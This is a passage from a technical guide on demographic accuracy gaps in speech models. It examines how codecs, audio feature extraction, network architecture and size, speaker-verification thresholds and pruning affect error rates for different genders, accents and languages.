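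Women's speech scored lower with every codec. The table gives Cohen's d, the difference between the two genders' average scores divided by the standard deviation within a gender. The last column converts d into a probability, assuming scores are normally distributed with the same spread for both genders.

| Codec | Kilobits per second | Cohen's d | Chance that a random man's recording scores above a random woman's |
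|---|---|---|---|
| G.711, μ-law version | 64 | 1.24 | 81% |
| G.711, A-law version | 64 | 1.18 | 80% |
| G.729A | 8 | 1.06 | 77% |
| Opus | 8 | 0.87 | 73% |
| Opus | 6 | 0.80 | 72% |
| EnCodec | 6 | 0.18 | 55% |

G.711 uses about ten times as much data per second as EnCodec at this setting, yet has a much larger gender difference. This difference does not show up in average quality either. On a separate set of English recordings, μ-law G.711 scored 3.03 and EnCodec scored 2.92.

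The likely reason is that G.711 samples at 8 kHz, which removes everything above 4 kHz, while EnCodec keeps higher frequencies. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) helps separate the effect of the sample rate from that of the codec. It uses TIMIT to test aligners, which are programs that mark where each word starts and stops. Lowering the sample rate to 8 kHz increased the average timing error of one version of the Montreal Forced Aligner from 19.1 to 25.3 milliseconds, and adding G.711 left it at 25.3. For Qwen3-ForcedAligner, the error rose from 30.1 to 52.7 milliseconds at 8 kHz and was 50.1 with G.711. A third aligner hardly changed under either condition, so models can respond very differently to losing the same frequencies. These figures cover all speakers together, but they suggest that much of the gender difference with telephone codecs is again due to the lower sample rate.

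Changing the codec can also replace one gap between groups with another. Altwlkany and colleagues compared Germanic and Romance languages using recordings in 17 languages. EnCodec reproduced Romance languages better, with an effect size (d) of about 0.35 at 6 kilobits per second, compared with 0.13 for G.711. At 12 kilobits per second, EnCodec's average score was 3.14 for Dutch and 3.46 for Spanish. They found no meaningful differences by age, race or dialect region in TIMIT. Descript had very small language differences, but that result is unreliable because its compressed files were sometimes eight times larger than they should have been.

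All of these scores predict sound quality, not recognition errors. In *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?*, Okocha and Grant (2026) checked how well such scores track errors. They ran three collections of African speech through seven neural codecs, then passed the output to a speech recognizer and a speaker-verification model. For conversations in African-accented English, ViSQOL had a correlation of −0.74 with word error rate across codec settings, so settings with better scores usually caused fewer errors. The correlation was only −0.26 for UTMOS, which predicts quality without comparing the output to the original. NISQA, a similar predictor, gave its highest score to a setting of the codec WavTokenizer at which the recognizer got 68% of words wrong.

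This supports using ViSQOL to compare codecs, but it does not show that a difference in ViSQOL scores between men and women leads to a difference in recognition errors. A recognizer trained on a lot of telephone speech might handle women's G.711 recordings nearly as well as men's. The difference in scores is a good reason to measure recognition errors directly for each group.

In the African benchmark, the recognizer Whisper-large-v3 got 17.3% of words wrong on uncompressed conversations, at least 28% after compression with any codec in the main comparison, and 76% with SemantiCodec at its most aggressive setting. The exact loss is uncertain because the paper reports two error rates for the DAC codec at 8 kilobits per second, 29.7% and 21.2%, apparently for the same 49 recordings and the same recognizer. The codec therefore added either about 12 or about 4 percentage points. All the test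 speech is African, so the benchmark can't be used to tell whether these speakers lose more accuracy than others.

A codec can preserve the words while losing much of what identifies the voice, so developers of speaker verification need a separate test. In the same benchmark, one setting of FocalCodec and one of SemantiCodec gave similar word error rates, 34.9% and 35.9%. But the equal error rate for verification (the error rate at the threshold where false rejects and false accepts are equally common) was 4.1% with FocalCodec and 0.1% with SemantiCodec.

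Image compression involves a similar choice. JPEG, the most common format for photographs, rounds off fine detail within blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and usually stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. It is most likely to remove low-contrast detail, so photographs of people with dark skin in poor light could plausibly lose more facial detail than photographs of other people. A developer of a face-recognition model can check this by compressing the same test photographs at several quality settings and comparing each group's errors.

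### From a waveform to features

The next losses occur in the front end, the part of the software that turns the sound wave into the model's input. For one second of speech sampled at 16 kHz, a typical front end works as follows:

1. **Framing.** Cut the 16,000 samples into frames of 25 milliseconds, or 400 samples, starting a new frame every 10 milliseconds. This gives 98 overlapping frames.
2. **Windowing.** Fade each frame at its edges, usually with a Hamming window, so that the abrupt cuts do not add false frequencies.
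3. **Frequency analysis.** Apply a Fourier transform, which measures the strength of each frequency in the frame, and square the results to get energies. With 400 samples, the measured frequencies are 16,000 / 400 = 40 Hz apart. This step discards the timing of the individual waves.
4. **Mel bands.** Add up the energies within overlapping triangular bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. With 40 bands, the second of speech becomes 98 × 40 = 3,920 numbers. Differences within a band mostly disappear.
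5. **Logarithm.** Take the logarithm of each band's energy. The result is the log-mel spectrogram, and many developers stop here.
6. **Cosine transform.** To get MFCCs, describe each frame's pattern across the bands as a sum of cosine waves, and keep only the slowest ones. With 13 coefficients, 1,274 numbers remain.

If E(b) is the energy in band b and B is the number of bands, coefficient j is:

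c(j) = Σ log E(b) × cos(πj(b − ½) / B), summed over b = 1 to B

Coefficient 0 reflects the overall loudness of the frame, and coefficient 1 reflects the balance between low and high frequencies. Higher coefficients describe finer patterns across the bands. Keeping the first 13 preserves the broad shape that distinguishes one vowel from another and removes rapid changes between neighbouring bands. Developers usually also subtract each feature's average over the recording, which reduces the effect of the microphone.

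Many developers inherit these settings. *Characterising the Role of Pre-Processing Parameters in Audio-based Embedded Machine Learning* (Toussaint, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) lists seven earlier papers on small keyword spotters. Five used log-mel features, with 20 to 80 bands, and two used MFCCs. Most of the seven used standard values for frame length and step without testing alternatives.

### How features changed accuracy and the gender gap

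In the larger study by Hutiri and colleagues, the choice between log-mel features and MFCCs mattered most for the weakest models. The low-latency architecture at 8 kHz was clearly more accurate with MFCCs on all five datasets. The difference was smaller for the standard architecture at 16 kHz, and MFCCs had no advantage there on Google Speech Commands.

The effect of feature type on reliability bias depended on the dataset. Among the low-latency models at 8 kHz, log-mel features gave a lower median reliability bias than MFCCs on Kinyarwanda and both English datasets (including Google Speech Commands), but a higher one on German and French.

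On Google Speech Commands, switching from log-mel features to MFCCs reversed the gender gap in low-latency models at 8 kHz, from higher accuracy for women to higher accuracy for men, although the best accuracy was similar with both. On the other datasets, changing the features altered the size of the gap but almost never its direction. The German, French and other English models always favoured men, and the Kinyarwanda models nearly always favoured women. The gender labels in Google Speech Commands came from listeners, so mislabelled voices may have affected the reversal.

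An effect found at one sample rate may not hold at another. In their earlier study, which used only Google Speech Commands, Toussaint and colleagues compared feature types on models trained at 16 kHz. The gender gap was smaller with MFCCs for the low-latency architecture and smaller with log-mel features for the standard architecture. The low-latency result is the opposite of their later result at 8 kHz on the same dataset. This may be partly because one study compared averages and the other medians, but neither feature type can be assumed to reduce the gap.

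With log-mel features, accuracy dropped quickly as the number of bands rose from 20 to 80. This may be partly because the lowest bands become too narrow. With 80 bands up to 8 kHz, the bands near 100 Hz are only about 25 Hz apart, while a 25-millisecond frame gives one measurement every 40 Hz. The extra bands enlarge the input without adding much information.

The number of bands had no consistent effect on the gender gap. For French and the larger English dataset, more bands reduced reliability bias but also reduced accuracy. For Kinyarwanda, fewer bands reduced reliability bias and improved accuracy. German and Google Speech Commands showed no clear trend.

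MFCCs were much less sensitive. Using 20 bands and 10 or 11 coefficients reduced arithmetic with almost no effect on accuracy or reliability bias. Hutiri and colleagues therefore recommend testing 20 and 32 bands with 10 and 11 coefficients. Testing these combinations with all the study's frame lengths and steps requires 48 models for each architecture and sample rate instead of 864.

Frame length and window function had no significant effect on reliability bias in the larger study. Li and Russell found that analysis window length and mel band width made little difference for children's speech, but the frequency limit mattered more. A developer with little computing time should test the sample rate and feature type first.

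### Does the mel scale disadvantage tonal languages?

In a tonal language, the pitch of a syllable can change its meaning. The Mandarin syllable "ma", for instance, can mean "mother", "horse" or "scold". Chauhan and Pundhir (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Bias in Mel-Scale Representations*, argue that mel bands are too wide at low frequencies to preserve these differences. A common formula for the mel scale is:

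mel(f) = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f / 700)

By this formula, 8,000 Hz corresponds to 2,840 mels. Forty overlapping bands divide that range into 41 equal steps of about 69 mels. One mel near frequency f covers 0.621 × (1 + f / 700) Hz, which is 0.80 Hz at 200 Hz. Neighbouring bands are about 69 × 0.80 = 55 Hz apart near 200 Hz and about 290 Hz apart near 4,000 Hz. Chauhan and Pundhir give 58.6 Hz for the spacing near 200 Hz. They assume that listeners can hear a change of 1%, or 2 Hz, and conclude that the bands are 29 times too coarse.

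To test this, they trained speech recognizers with seven front ends on five tonal and six non-tonal languages from Common Voice. All the recognizers had the same type of network and 5 million parameters. ERB and Bark are two other scales based on human hearing. The constant-Q transform (CQT) spaces its bands like musical notes, 12 to an octave. LEAF and SincNet learn their bands during training. PCEN keeps the mel bands but adjusts each one for its recent loudness. The spacings in the table are calculated from the scales' standard definitions and the number of bands.

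| Front end | Approximate spacing near 200 Hz | Error, tonal | Error, non-tonal | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel | 55 Hz | 31.2% | 18.7% | 12.5 |
| Mel with PCEN | 55 Hz | 28.9% | 18.2% | 10.7 |
| ERB | 47 Hz | 26.4% | 17.8% | 8.6 |
| Bark | 85–100 Hz | 27.2% | 18.1% | 9.1 |
| CQT | 12 Hz | 28.8% | 19.2% | 9.6 |
| LEAF | learned | 25.8% | 17.5% | 8.3 |
| SincNet | learned | 30.8% | 18.5% | 12.3 |

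ERB and LEAF reduced the accuracy gap between the two groups of languages by about a third and made the recognizer more accurate for both. ERB added 1% to the running time of the front end, and LEAF added 8%.

The size of the difference is hard to interpret because Chauhan and Pundhir counted wrong characters for tonal languages and wrong words for the rest. A word is wrong if any of its characters is wrong, so word error rates are usually higher. Measuring words throughout would therefore probably raise the tonal languages' error rates and widen the difference. The unit also varies among the tonal languages, because a Mandarin character represents a whole syllable and a Thai letter represents roughly one sound. The languages also differ in script and possibly in the amount of training data, and either could produce a gap with any front end.

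Measuring the change in errors within each language avoids the problem of units. LEAF reduced errors by 19% to 24% in every tonal language and by 5% to 7% in every non-tonal one. In a separate test of how well the features distinguish sounds, accuracy rose from 71.2% with mel to 82.4% with ERB on tones, but only from 85.3% to 86.8% on vowels. These are the strongest results in the paper, and they suggest that the front end particularly affects pitch information.

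The headline figures do not match the results for individual languages. With mel features, the individual results average 32.2% for the five tonal languages and 19.0% for the six others, compared with 31.2% and 18.7% in the headline figures. Unequal weights cannot explain the mismatch, because no weighting of the five tonal languages gives both 31.2% with mel and 25.8% with LEAF. The two sets of figures may come from different training runs. LEAF reduced the difference between the two groups by 44% according to the individual results and by 34% according to the headline figures, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

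The proposed cause also fits the results poorly. If coarse spacing near 200 Hz were the main problem, CQT should have reduced the difference most, and Bark, which has wider spacing than mel, should have increased it. Instead, Bark reduced the difference by 27%, slightly more than CQT did. ERB spacing is only about 15% finer than mel near 200 Hz, and a mel front end with 48 bands would match it. PCEN reduced the difference without changing the spacing. These front ends differ in several ways, so the comparison does not rule out an effect of spacing, but something else must explain much of the improvement.

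The 2 Hz standard also does not follow from what listeners can hear, because noticing that one tone has changed frequency is different from separating two tones that sound together. Mel bands overlap, so when a tone changes frequency, some of its energy shifts from one band to the next. For example, two of the 40 bands are centred at about 195 and 252 Hz. A pure tone at 200 Hz would divide its energy between them 91 to 9, and a tone at 210 Hz would divide it 74 to 26. In practice, the short frame blurs this shift, but it does so with every frequency scale.

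A voice also contains harmonics, which are multiples of its basic pitch. When the pitch rises from 200 to 210 Hz, the fourth harmonic moves from 800 to 840 Hz. Mel bands are about 92 Hz apart there, so the harmonic moves by 43% of the spacing, compared with 18% for the basic pitch. A network can therefore use the higher harmonics to detect the change, as long as the bands are narrower than the distance between neighboring harmonics. This holds up to roughly 2,500 Hz for a 200 Hz voice, but only up to about 900 Hz for a 100 Hz voice. If wide bands cause tone errors, people with deep voices should be the most affected. A developer can test this within a single language, which avoids the problems of comparing languages.

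MFCCs may be a bigger problem for tones than the mel scale is. The finest pattern that 13 coefficients can represent repeats about every seven bands, while the harmonics of a 200 Hz voice are only two or three bands apart around 600 Hz, so the cosine transform smooths the harmonics out. For a wake-word model in a tonal language, it is worth comparing log-mel features with MFCCs, as well as mel with ERB.

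### Comparing two front ends

Suppose a developer wants to know whether to replace 16 kHz log-mel features with 8 kHz MFCCs. This changes two things at once, so the comparison needs all four combinations of sample rate and feature type. The procedure is then:

1. **Start from the same recordings.** Produce every version from the originals, filtering before lowering the sample rate. Check that no group's originals came from a telephone or a stronger codec, because converting an 8 kHz recording to 16 kHz does not restore the missing frequencies.
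2. **Retrain for each front end.** A network trained on one kind of input will usually do badly on another. Keep the data, architecture and training time the same, and try the same set of learning rates for each version.
3. **Repeat the training.** Train at least five models per front end with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the examples. Use the same seeds for each front end.
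4. **Measure every group on the same test recordings.** For each seed, calculate how much the gap changed, along with each group's own change in error.
5. **Check the errors against the expected cause.** If the lower sample rate is responsible, errors should increase most on words with "s" or "f". If lost pitch detail is responsible, the model should confuse words that differ only in tone.
6. **Repeat the best options on the device.** Include its real microphone, any codec and the architecture that will ship.

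For example, the gap might grow by 2.4, 0.3, 1.9, −0.2 and 1.6 percentage points in five pairs of models. The average is 1.2 points and the standard deviation is 1.1. The 95% confidence interval is 1.2 ± 2.78 × 1.1 / √5, or about −0.2 to 2.6 points, so the increase could still be due to chance in training. Ten pairs with the same average and spread would give an interval of about 0.4 to 2.0 points.

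This interval covers only the randomness of training. To also account for the limited number of test speakers, the developer should resample whole speakers and recalculate the average change each time. If the test set is too small to settle the question, recording more speakers will help more than training more models.

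## Choosing the architecture and model size

Once the input features are fixed, the developer needs a network that fits the device. The first step is usually to pick a small architecture, and this choice can change the accuracy gap between groups before anyone prunes or quantizes the model.

### Why a small network might favour common speech patterns

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average error over all the training examples, so common kinds of speech count for more. Suppose 90% of the recordings come from speakers with one accent and 10% from speakers with another, and the network can learn only one more pattern. One pattern would cut the larger group's error rate by 1 point, which lowers the average by 0.9 points. Another would cut the smaller group's error rate by 5 points, which lowers the average by only 0.5 points. The network will tend to learn the first pattern.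 A larger network could learn both, so shrinking the network should raise the smaller group's error rate more.

The prediction fails if both groups depend on the same patterns, because a smaller network then gets worse for everyone at about the same rate. It also fails if the larger network was already inaccurate for the smaller group, which then has little accuracy left to lose. Extra capacity doesn't always help with new speakers, because a large network can memorize the few recordings it has from a small group without learning what those speakers have in common.

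Two networks with the same number of weights but different layouts could differ in how well they carry over from one kind of voice to another. A convolutional filter that detects a pattern at one frequency can also detect it at slightly higher frequencies, which is useful because women's vocal-tract resonances are on average higher than men's. A dense layer has to learn the pattern separately at each frequency.

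### Two small keyword spotters

Hutiri and colleagues compared a standard network with two convolutional layers to a low-latency network with one. The low-latency network had lower median accuracy on all five datasets. Its median reliability bias tended to be higher and varied more with the feature settings, but the difference was modest. In their analysis of variance, the average effect of architecture accounted for about 13% of the variation in accuracy and only 1% of the variation in reliability bias.

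On Google Speech Commands, the standard network tended to be more accurate for men and the low-latency network for women. Reliability bias doesn't show which gender has the higher accuracy, so a developer who tracked only that measure could switch architectures, see little change, and not notice that the new network is less accurate for the other gender. On each of the other four datasets, both networks were more accurate for the same gender.

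Every training batch was balanced by gender, so unequal numbers of men and women can't explain these results. The network's architecture might explain them, but so might chance, since the researchers trained each configuration only once. Among the most accurate models, the low-latency network had the lower reliability bias at 16 kHz but the higher bias at 8 kHz.

Some wake-word systems use a small network to wake a larger one, as one version of Apple's "Hey Siri" did. Hutiri and Ding point out in their paper on edge intelligence that the second network can catch the first one's false alarms, but it can't recover a call that the first one missed. Suppose the small network misses 3% of calls from one group and 8% from another, and the large network misses 2% of the calls it receives from either group. The whole system then misses 4.9% and 9.8%, so nearly all of the small network's 5-point gap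 remains. Lowering the small network's threshold would help, but would also wake the large network more often and use more battery.

### Speaker verification on VoxCeleb

In *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*, an early study of model size in speaker verification, Hutiri and Ding (2022) tested two networks from a public competition. The larger has 8 million parameters and the smaller, designed for speed, has 1.4 million. The competition's organisers had trained both on VoxCeleb 2, which contains about a million clips of 5,994 celebrities, 61% of them men and 29% American. Hutiri and Ding tested the networks on a separate set of 1,190 celebrities. Each pair of test clips came from either the same person or two people of the same gender and nationality.

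They set one threshold for everybody, at the point that minimized this cost overall:

cost = false-reject rate + 19 × false-accept rate

The factor of 19 comes from assuming that only 5% of attempts are genuine. The table shows the results for the larger network in groups with at least ten speakers. Hutiri and Ding published the two error rates as ratios and describe them as relative to the average. The ratios match their published costs only if the reference group is American men, so the percentages below use that group as the reference.

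| Group | Speakers | False accepts | False rejects | Cost at shared threshold | Cost at group's own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American men | 431 | 0.11% | 11.0% | 0.130 | 0.122 |
| American women | 368 | 0.22% | 10.2% | 0.142 | 0.140 |
| British men | 127 | 0.37% | 7.7% | 0.148 | 0.140 |
| British women | 88 | 0.83% | 6.8% | 0.226 | 0.172 |
| Canadian men | 29 | 0.05% | 10.3% | 0.114 | 0.104 |
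| Canadian women | 25 | 0.33% | 16.2% | 0.224 | 0.202 |
| Australian men | 25 | 0.12% | 11.8% | 0.140 | 0.136 |
| Australian women | 12 | 0.59% | 6.6% | 0.178 | 0.154 |
| Indian men | 15 | 0.71% | 5.5% | 0.190 | 0.144 |
| Irish men | 13 | 0.18% | 12.8% | 0.162 | 0.160 |
| Norwegian men | 13 | 0.65% | 27.7% | 0.398 | 0.396 |
| Indian women | 11 | 1.38% | 13.7% | 0.400 | 0.318 |

Women had a higher cost than men in all five nationalities where the table has both, but the reasons differ between groups. The network rejects British women less often than American men but accepts impostors posing as them about eight times as often, which suggests that the shared threshold is too low for British women. Giving them their own threshold reduces their cost by about a quarter. Indian women have more errors of both kinds, and their cost stays more than twice that of Indian men even with separate thresholds.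 The network itself seems to be worse at telling their voices apart, although a sample of 11 women is too small to be sure.

The weighting also affects which group appears disadvantaged. If a false accept counted the same as a false reject, British women would do better than American men. A household smart speaker that receives mostly genuine requests might reasonably use a factor much smaller than 19.

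For groups of women, the cost at the shared threshold averaged 1.37 times the cost at the group's own threshold, and for groups of men it averaged 1.09 times. Excluding groups of only five to seven people lowers these averages to 1.17 and 1.08. All these figures somewhat overstate the benefit of separate thresholds, because Hutiri and Ding chose each group's threshold on the same recordings they used to measure its benefit, and a threshold chosen that way can never do worse than the shared one on those recordings.

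The smaller network did not consistently have larger gaps between groups. Hutiri and Ding plotted its results without tabulating them, and compared each group's cost with the network's own overall cost. By this measure, ten groups did relatively better with the smaller network, seven with the larger one, and American men did equally well with both. The gap between men's and women's error curves was wider with the smaller network for American, British and Irish speakers, about the same for Australians, Canadians and Indians, and narrower for Norwegians.

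Even where the gaps did change, network size may not be the cause. The larger network also used 64 frequency bands instead of 40, combined frames differently, and was trained with a different objective on recordings with added noise and echo. Any of these differences could help some speakers more than others.

### Newer speaker-verification models

In a 2013 competition for speaker recognition on mobile devices, all 12 systems made more errors for women than for men, 49% more on average. The usual explanation was that the training data had twice as many men. In *InterBias-SV*, Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on recordings from Common Voice, and nine of them had a lower error rate for women. The average equal error rate was 11.0% for women and 11.7% for men.

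The gender gap ranged from 0.04 to 3.5 percentage points. The three largest gaps were in general speech models that were not specifically trained to tell speakers apart. The seven models with that training had gaps of 0.1 to 1.1 points. Larger versions did not consistently have smaller gaps. The gap rose from 0.8 points for ECAPA-TDNN to 1.1 for its larger version, but fell from 1.3 for WavLM-Base to 0.04 for WavLM-Large. With 5,000 trials per gender and an error rate of 11%, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 1.2 points, so most of these differences are too small to interpret.

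These results don't contradict the VoxCeleb study, because an equal error rate uses a separate threshold for each gender, which hides any harm from a shared threshold. The speakers and recordings also differ. Kamel and colleagues warn that their software could silently replace one model with another, and that they can't confirm for every result which model produced it. Their data give reason to doubt that women always get worse results, but don't support choosing a particular model.

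Gaps between genders averaged 0.9 points on clean recordings and between 1.2 and 4.9 points in noise, depending on the type and level of noise. However, the noisy tests had only 555 trials per gender. With that few trials and a true error rate of 15% for both genders, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 1.7 points.

### Speech recognizers of different sizes

In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) compared nine speech recognizers. A typical recognizer has an encoder, which turns sound into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder, which turns the vectors into text. In five of the nine, the decoder is a large language model pretrained on written text. Three model families come in more than one size, and these give the most direct evidence on the effect of size. The accent results are from Common Voice and the ethnicity results from Fair-Speech.

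| Model | Parameters | Accent: worst-group WER | Accent: group gap | Ethnicity: worst-group WER | Ethnicity: group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 0.24 billion | 20.3% | 14.0 | 18.6% | 14.0 |
| Whisper-medium | 0.76 billion | 13.2% | 9.0 | 12.4% | 8.6 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 1.5 billion | 19.0% | 15.4 | 10.2% | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 11.1% | 7.0 | 11.0% | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 8.0% | 3.6 | 8.5% | 5.7 |
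| Granite-Speech-2B | 2 billion | 10.4% | 7.3 | 13.4% | 8.1 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 8 billion | 16.1% | 11.8 | 12.1% | 6.8 |

The ethnicity results fit the capacity argument fairly well. In all three families, the larger models had a lower worst-group error and a smaller group gap. The Qwen models are the most relevant to phones, since at 4 bits per parameter they would take up about 0.3 and 0.85 gigabytes. Choosing the smaller Qwen model raises the error rate by 2.5 points for Black speakers but only 0.2 points for White speakers. In the Granite family, however, the gap between Black and White speakers grew from 3.4 points in the smaller model to 4.5 in the larger one.

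Larger models handled accents better in the Qwen family but not in the Granite family. Whisper-large-v3 had a higher error rate than Whisper-medium because it inserted more invented text, even though it was better at recognizing the words. On 511 clips of Indian-accented speech, the share of words that Whisper replaced with a wrong word fell as model size increased, from 12.9% to 10.0% to 8.3%. But inserted words rose from 1.5% in the medium model to 9.6% in the large one, and 43% of those insertions came from loops in which the model repeated a phrase. A single loop can add dozens of words, so a developer who sees a result like this should check how many recordings are responsible.

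Ginjala and colleagues conclude that the encoder matters more for fairness than the size of the language model. They base this mainly on three recognizers, each with about 2 billion parameters, that compress the sound by different amounts before passing it to the language model. The ratio between the worst- and best-served accents was 1.82 for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which compresses least, 2.00 for Canary-Qwen-2.5B and 3.30 for Granite-Speech-2B, which compresses most. The two Granite models also support this conclusion, because they share an encoder and the larger language model did not reduce the accent gap.

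For ethnicity, the order appears to reverse, with a ratio of 2.53 for Granite-Speech-2B and 3.03 for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. But Granite makes more errors for all seven ethnic groups, and its gap in percentage points is larger too. Its ratio is lower only because its best-served group also has a fairly high error rate. This explanation is simpler than the one Ginjala and colleagues suggest, which is that strong compression may remove cues that matter for accents but not for ethnicity.

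The three recognizers come from different companies and were trained on different data, which Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge could explain some of the differences in results. Three models are also too few to separate the effect of compression from the effects of their other differences. A developer could still reasonably try an encoder that compresses less before moving to a larger language model.

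### Searching for a fairer architecture

Face-recognition researchers have gone further and used a program to design the network. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) first trained 29 existing architectures with different optimizers, learning rates and training objectives, in 355 runs. They used gender-balanced parts of two collections of celebrity photographs, CelebA and VGGFace2. For each test photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people the model placed closer to it than the nearest picture of the same person. Their disparity measure was the difference between the average counts for men and women.

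Among models with an error rate below 30%, the correlation between error and disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2. Choosing the most accurate architecture therefore did not reliably give a small disparity, though the very best models on VGGFace2 had both low error and low disparity.

The researchers then ran an automated search over training settings and 729 variants of one accurate architecture. The program trained candidates briefly, continued with the promising ones, and looked for both low error and low disparity. On CelebA, it found three networks with error rates of 3% to 4%. On new test photographs, these had lower error and lower disparity than every existing architecture with an error rate below 10%.

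Dooley and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that bias is inherent in the architecture, because the training objective and optimizer also changed the disparity of a given architecture. When they retrained the best models from three random starting points, some varied a lot between runs. The disparity measure can also be unstable, since one photograph with thousands of wrong matches can shift a group's average. Their search did not limit model size, so developers building models for phones or microcontrollers would need to add a limit.

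### Comparing architectures fairly

Few development teams can do hundreds of training runs, but most can compare two or three architectures. The candidates should have the same training data, input features, added noise and training objective, which the two VoxCeleb networks did not. But teams should tune the learning rate separately for each architecture, trying the same number of values for each, because a shared value may work well for one network and poorly for another.

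If a smaller network makes more errors overall, its accuracy gap between groups may be larger for that reason alone. To check, the developer can train each architecture at several widths and compare the gaps at the same average error. Suppose architecture A has gaps of 3, 4 and 5 percentage points at average error rates of 8%, 10% and 12%, and architecture B has a gap of 6 points at 11%. At 11%, A's gap would be about 4.5 points. B's gap is 3 points larger than that of the version of A with 8% error, and about half of this difference is associated with B's lower accuracy and half with its design. Stopping A's training early would also raise its error, but narrowing the network gives a better comparison, because a partly trained network may have learned the common patterns before the rarer ones.

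The remaining 1.5 points could still be due to chance, so the developer should train both architectures from several random seeds. Runs that share a seed aren't matched pairs, because the two networks have different weights to initialize. If five runs of each architecture differ by 1.5 points on average, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.5 to 3.5 points. With ten runs of each and the same averages and spread, it narrows to about 0.2 to 2.8.

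The matched comparison helps explain a gap, but users will get the model that fits on the device, so the final choice should rest on each group's error rate at the size that will ship. If two architectures perform similarly, both are worth keeping until after compression, which can widen the gap between groups more in one than in the other.

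## Why pruning can hurt one group more than another

If the chosen network is still too large for the device, the developer can prune it. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) report in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* that a pruned network usually does much better than one of the same size trained from scratch. But removing weights changes the model's output for every user, and some groups can lose much more accuracy than others.

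### How pruning methods choose what to remove

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. It usually works as follows:

1. Train the full network.
2. Rank the weights by absolute value, either within each layer or across the whole network.
3. Set the smallest ones to zero.
4. Train the network a little more, so that the remaining weights can compensate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network reaches the target sparsity.

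*Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm* (Good, Lin and colleagues, 2022) points out that developers usually train with a penalty on large weights. The penalty pulls each weight towards zero unless the weight helps to reduce errors, so a weight that ends up tiny probably made little difference on average across all the training data. It may still have mattered a lot for a few speakers.

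Pruning also cuts running time by a smaller percentage than it cuts weights. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh, 2023), an image network with 95% sparsity needed 81% less arithmetic but ran only 1.8 times as fast, even with software designed for sparse networks. Some chips can skip zeros only if the zeros follow a fixed pattern, such as two in every four weights.

Activation-aware pruning also considers how strong a signal each weight receives. The best-known version is Wanda, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. The developer runs a small set of calibration examples through the network and scores each weight:

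score = |weight| × size of its input across the calibration examples

Wanda then removes the lowest-scoring weights feeding into each unit, without further training. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of a language model with 7 billion parameters, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60% to 54% with Wanda and to 47% with magnitude pruning.

The choice of calibration examples could affect groups differently. Suppose a unit has two weights, 0.5 and 0.3, and pruning must remove one. The first weight's input has a typical size of 0.1 for group A and 1.0 for group B, while the second's is 0.7 for both. Magnitude pruning removes the second weight because it is smaller. If 95% of the calibration recordings come from group A, Wanda scores the weights 0.12 and 0.21 and removes the first, which group B needs. With equal numbers of recordings from each group, the scores are 0.36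 and 0.21, and Wanda keeps the first weight.

Layer removal deletes whole layers, which makes the network faster on any hardware. In many modern networks, each layer adds a correction to the output of the layer below, so the developer can skip a layer and pass its input straight to the next one. Kolluri and colleagues removed the top layers of the encoder in Whisper large this way.

None of these methods checks what happens to each group.

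### Slope and curvature

Tran and colleagues' theory concerns the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. For a classifier, the loss on one example is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases from its current value. The gradient's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squares of these numbers. It gives the rate at which the loss increases when the weights change in the direction that increases it fastest.

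The Hessian describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. It is a table with a row and a column for every weight, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upwards most sharply. Near a minimum, a small change to the weights has little effect on the loss if this eigenvalue is small, but can raise the loss steeply if it is large.

The same weights give different losses on different groups' data. Training adjusts the weights toward a minimum of the average loss, where the loss for any one group may still have a nonzero gradient.

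Pruning moves the network to a new position. Let d be the list of changes to the weights, g a group's gradient and H its Hessian. For small changes, the group's extra loss is approximately:

extra loss ≈ g · d + ½ × d · Hd

The first term multiplies each slope by the change in that weight and adds up the results. It is largest when pruning moves the network straight up the group's steepest slope, so it can't exceed the gradient norm times the length of d. The second term is largest when pruning moves the network in the most sharply curved direction. Together, these limits give Tran and colleagues' bound:

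extra loss ≤ gradient norm × |d| + ½ × largest eigenvalue × |d|²

The full version has a remainder that grows with the cube of |d|, so it matters little for small changes. Without retraining, |d| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights that pruning removed. For example, removing 10,000 weights of size 0.005 gives a length of 0.5. Removing the smallest weights keeps |d| as short as possible for a given sparsity, but both groups still experience the same change:

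| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 1 | 3 |
| Slope term, with \|d\| = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Curvature term, with \|d\| = 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Upper limit on extra loss | 0.175 | 0.575 |

An extra loss of 0.175 means the probability of the correct answer typically falls to 84% of its earlier value, and an extra loss of 0.575 means it typically falls to 56%.

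Tran and colleagues also show what tends to make the two terms large. The upper limit on a group's gradient norm rises with the model's prediction errors on that group. For a yes-or-no classifier, the upper limit on the largest eigenvalue rises with those errors and with the average of p(1 − p), where p is the model's output. That product is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.05 at p = 0.95. A wake-word model that gives one group's calls scores around 0.55 and another's scores around 0.95 may be equally accurate for both before pruning, but pruning could reduce accuracy much more for the first group.

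### How the average can hide a loss

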